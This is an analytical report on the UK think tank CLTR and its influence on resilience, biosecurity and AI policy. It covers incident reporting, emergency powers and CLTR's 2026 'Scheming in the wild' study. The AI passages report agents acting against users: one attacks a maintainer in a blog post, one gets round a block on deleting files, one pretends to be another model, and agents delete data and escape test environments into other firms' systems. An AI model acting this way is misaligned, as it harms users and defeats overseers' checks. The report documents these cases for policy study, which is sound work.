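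In October 2024, the government issued screening guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA and for their customers. The guidance recommends that companies check both the sequence ordered and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Compliance is voluntary, whereas *Future Proof* had called for screening of all orders, including imports, and for regulation if companies did not do this themselves. CLTR had asked for action three years earlier, but many companies were already following an industry protocol from 2017, and the United States had issued its own screening framework a few months before the UK's guidance.

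### How Founders Pledge judged CLTR's record

In August 2023 Founders Pledge published a profile recommending CLTR to donors. According to Longterm Wiki's copy, Founders Pledge credited CLTR with helping the Cabinet Office prepare the new Biological Security Strategy and getting its recommendations included.

Founders Pledge offered thin evidence for this. To show that the government had adopted CLTR's recommendations, it linked to CLTR's own response to the strategy. To show that CLTR had helped, it linked to the government's public call for evidence, which anyone could answer. CLTR may have done much more in private, but these links don't show it.

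Founders Pledge isn't a disinterested judge either. It received SFF's grants on CLTR's behalf and has also funded CLTR, according to its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. Evaluators naturally fund organisations they like, so this doesn't prove bias. But Founders Pledge has a stake in its choices looking good, so its profile isn't independent evidence that CLTR's advice influenced the government's decisions.

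### What the 2025 action plan left undone

The Labour government's Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 took a similar approach to the Framework. It aimed to assess the country's resilience, help the whole of society prepare and strengthen the public sector's emergency system. The first aim partly meets the calls from CLTR, the Academy and the Lords committee for vulnerability assessments. The government also published an analysis of chronic risks. Ginns had worried in 2023 that these would end up on a "secondary or subordinate register", and publication at least made them more visible.

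Some of CLTR's other ideas had made little progress. *Future Proof* had asked the Treasury to lower the standard 3.5% rate at which it discounts future costs and benefits. At that rate, preventing £1 million of damage 30 years from now is worth only about £356,000 today, so long-term precautions can look like poor value. The Treasury kept the rate in its 2022 guidance.

The action plan also did not create a Government Chief Risk Officer or an independent institute. By then the UK's official Covid-19 Inquiry, a much more powerful advocate for outside scrutiny than CLTR, had called for an independent statutory body to advise on the country's preparedness and assess it. The Inquiry made that recommendation in July 2024.

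## What has the centre done in AI policy, and who has taken it up?

By the end of 2026 the UK government was working on a way to report serious AI incidents and a plan for responding to AI emergencies. CLTR and several other organisations had asked for both, but the government had made neither law. The firmest official backing for CLTR's AI work is funding from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute paid for CLTR's main study of 2026, a count of cases in which AI systems appeared to act against their users' wishes.

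### The Ministry of Defence's AI strategy

Several early AI proposals concerned defence. In written evidence to the Lords inquiry on extreme risks, Ord suggested a risk unit in the Ministry of Defence. It would keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems, run frequent scenario exercises and review the UK's definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which differed from the one most other countries used. *Future Proof* made similar requests.

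Some accounts credit CLTR with influencing the ministry's AI strategy of June 2022. The strategy commits the ministry to keeping human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons. But that commitment applies regardless of any use of AI in strategic systems, so it doesn't exclude what Ord wanted to rule out. The resemblance is also weak evidence of CLTR's influence, because many people wanted humans to stay in charge of nuclear weapons. CLTR would pass the test used above for resilience policy only if the match were closer and someone outside CLTR connected its advice with the ministry's decision.

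### The briefing with the Alan Turing Institute

CLTR's first major AI publication with an official partner was *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for policymakers produced with CETaS, the security research centre of the Alan Turing Institute. The institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, supported the research through its defence and security programme. The guide sorts risks by whether they arise while developers are designing and testing a system, when people first use it, or later, as it spreads through society. It gives the government three goals at every stage: ensuring that officials see and understand the risks, that developers and users follow good practice, and that the law gives them reasons to do so.

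One risk identified in the guide is that a system built for business may tolerate more errors than a public service can. According to *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023), a law firm summary from CMS Law-Now, the cumulative effect of many such errors is hard to measure.

Suppose a council buys a fraud detector designed for online shops. The developer has accepted that it will wrongly flag 2% of honest customers, because a shop loses little by delaying an order. The council uses it on 50,000 honest benefit claimants and wrongly flags 1,000 of them. If the council repeats the check every year, and each year's errors are independent, almost one in ten of these claimants will be wrongly flagged at least once in five years.

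The government could see the problem only if the council published its error rate and reported cases of harm. Good practice would be to test the detector on benefit claims before using it, and to have a person check each flag before stopping a payment. A regulator could enforce this by suspending the detector or making the council compensate people. The scheme helps officials notice that a fault in design may only become serious years later, but it doesn't help them decide which risks to tackle first or how much to spend on them.

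### Reporting AI incidents

CLTR's next major proposal dealt with the first of those goals. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane argued that the UK should collect reports of AI failures, much as aviation and medicine do for accidents and errors. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had no central, up-to-date picture of them. Individual regulators would receive some reports, but probably few about the new kinds of harm that the most advanced models might cause.

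He recommended three immediate steps. First, the government should report incidents in its own use of AI, perhaps by extending its standard for publishing information about the algorithms it uses. Second, it should ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were. Third, the department should build a team to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database. Officials could have begun most of this work without a new law.

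The reports were meant to cover everything from wrongly withdrawn benefits to the use of AI in developing biological weapons, which involves both of CLTR's main subjects. CLTR published the paper shortly before the July 2024 general election, hoping to influence the next government, according to Verdict's *New report calls for UK government to implement greater AI safety incident monitoring*.

### Emergency powers

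On 30 September 2025, during the governing Labour Party's annual conference, CLTR published 34 proposals for dealing with an AI emergency. It wanted ministers to include them in an AI bill that the government had long delayed. Gevao, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes a framework modelled on the UK's approach to biological security:

- **Anticipation:** the government gets information about threats from the most advanced AI and plans for different scenarios.
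- **Prevention:** government and companies manage the threats they already know about.
- **Preparation:** officials and leading AI companies regularly rehearse their response.
- **Response:** ministers have legal powers to make companies act quickly during an incident.

The emergency powers would let the government demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. This was tougher than CLTR's 2024 paper, which had concentrated on building the government's capacity to receive reports.

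Shaffer Shane, who also wrote this report, told TIME that in a crisis ministers might try to use laws written 20 or 50 years ago and find that they didn't work. He presented the proposals as an alternative to the European Union's approach of regulating the models themselves. He said they meant "accepting that you're not going to have those types of interventions" and that more dangerous models would be in wider use than he would like.

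This makes the package easier to accept for a government that wants American investment. It also means the strongest powers apply only once something has gone wrong. An order to cut off a model might come too late if an attacker has already downloaded a copy, and a foreign company might resist a British demand for information. Rehearsals and incident reports would still help in both cases.

Two months before CLTR, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined the same kind of planning in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for RAND, a large policy research organisation.

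### Counting cases in which AI goes its own way

In February 2026 CLTR turned to the loss of human control over AI. Longterm Wiki's copy of its AI page lists a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory", dated 2 February, and a paper on how the government could manage the risk, dated 3 February. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) later reported the results from the prototype.

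The three researchers define scheming as an AI system secretly pursuing goals that its developers or users don't want. Most of the evidence for it had come from experiments, which critics thought contrived. They instead looked for cases in ordinary use by searching the social network X for posts in which people had shared a screenshot of, or a link to, a conversation with an AI.

The researchers collected 3.39 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model filtered out 94.6% of them as clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each of these from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5, which meant that misbehaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

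An incident counted among the 698 if the AI seemed either to work against someone's intentions or to conceal something. It didn't have to do both, so the figure is not a count of scheming cases. Almost three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more. The highest-scoring incident, at 8, involved an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) that had offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the volunteer in charge rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

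Other cases were smaller but still unsettling. One system, blocked from deleting files, found another way to delete them. Another spent seven hours pretending to be a more capable model that it had failed to start. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' most damaging cases include a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business and the deletion of a database holding two and a half years of students' work, but they concede that the AI may simply have misunderstood what to do.

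The most important figure for policy is the rise in incidents, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. That is a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold. By the end, more people were using AI agents, several companies had released new ones, and users may have become better at documenting what went wrong. Nobody can tell from the count whether the average system had become more likely to misbehave, because the number of times people used these systems is unknown.

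The total is also less certain than it looks. To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts, and Claude agreed with their joint verdict slightly better than they had agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). That is a good result, but the sample is very small. If Claude wrongly passed just one post in 500, there would be about 370 false reports, roughly 40% of the 895, and a test on 52 posts would be unlikely to reveal the problem. The rise is more certain, because a steady error rate would add about the same share of posts each month, whereas the share that passed went from 0.2% to 0.6%.

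The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund used public money to pay for both the prototype and the writing of the study. The study recommends that AI safety institutes spend more on this kind of monitoring, which could bring CLTR more work. Officials would therefore do well to have someone outside CLTR check the method before they expand it.

### What the government has taken up

Ministers came closest to CLTR's position on 12 October 2026. The government said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. It would also explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems that escape human oversight. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre had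 begun to work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

All this closely resembles what CLTR had proposed, and it had asked for incident reporting more than two years earlier. The institute had paid for CLTR's study and helped issue the October announcement, so some officials almost certainly knew CLTR's arguments. CLTR is therefore more likely to have had some influence here than on the defence strategy.

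But many others also supported incident reporting. CLTR wrote in its 2024 paper that the American and Chinese governments, the EU and a broad consensus of experts already did. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, gave Parliament evidence in January on the bill that ministers now plan to use, whereas CLTR's 2025 proposals were meant for a separate AI bill.

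GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes how, in the preceding months, AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A government might well have acted after these incidents even without prompting from a think tank.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, also shows why the details of reporting rules matter. Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, did notify the EU, but European rules don't require an outside investigation. A British duty to report could have the same gaps. CLTR's 2024 proposal for a government team that investigates incidents would address the lack of an outside investigation, if the team had the power to get evidence from companies.

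A parliamentary committee has gone further than ministers. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* found that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models). Three of the ten gaps it listed match CLTR's 2025 proposals: companies don't have to report incidents, the government can't insist on access to models, and it lacks powers to restrict or halt their use. The committee also wanted evidence of safety before release and independent checks on companies' claims, the kind of regulation that CLTR had assumed the government would avoid.

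That assumption has held so far. The AI Security Institute still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), ministers want common international standards first and hope to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to get them.

In a BBC interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), his reasons were that American and Chinese companies build most of these models and that Britain could lose access to them if it passed such a law. Constantin notes in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026) that Reynolds said this after a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister.

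His objection is weaker against CLTR's emergency plans than against compulsory testing. Government rehearsals for accidents would give a company little reason to keep a model out of Britain, though the company might worry about a minister's power to switch the model off.

### Have donors steered UK policy towards extreme risks?

CLTR's critics can draw on a broader complaint from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which said in February 2024 that the government's view of AI safety was too narrow, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs and generative AI* (2024). The peers wanted more attention to economic opportunities and near-term harms. Decision Marketing's *Govt's AI apocalypse fears 'put UK tech goldrush at risk'* reports that they thought fears for human survival were exaggerated, although they did not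 rule out catastrophe and called for mandatory tests of high-risk models.

This was a criticism of the government's priorities. A more pointed version is that a few wealthy donors have paid for so many people to work on extreme risks that ministers hear too little about present harms. CLTR partly fits this description, since most of its known funding comes from donors who care about such risks. Their funding could matter even if they never told CLTR what to say. Ord and the founders held these views before SFF's first grant, so the donors probably chose CLTR because they agreed with it. Their money let it make its case to more officials, more often.

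CLTR's publications are a partial defence against any charge that it neglects the present harms of AI. The 2023 guide covered biased data and lost jobs. The 2024 paper dealt with discrimination, mistakes in marking students' exams and a man who killed himself after an AI system encouraged him to. The reporting system it proposed would have recorded present harms as well as warnings of worse ones. The balance has since shifted. Of the four most recent papers on CLTR's AI page, as copied by Longterm Wiki in March 2026, two are about loss of control, one is about emergencies and one is about Britain's role in international AI governance.

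The evidence that donors have steered the government itself is weaker. CLTR was only one of more than two dozen civil-society organisations that reviewed the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), alongside the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Society. By autumn 2026 the head of MI5 was warning publicly about AI, and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had told MPs that they left over safety. Even so, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government that still couldn't agree how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover. Ministers keep putting off a law on frontier AI, which donors would presumably have obtained if they had captured British AI policy.
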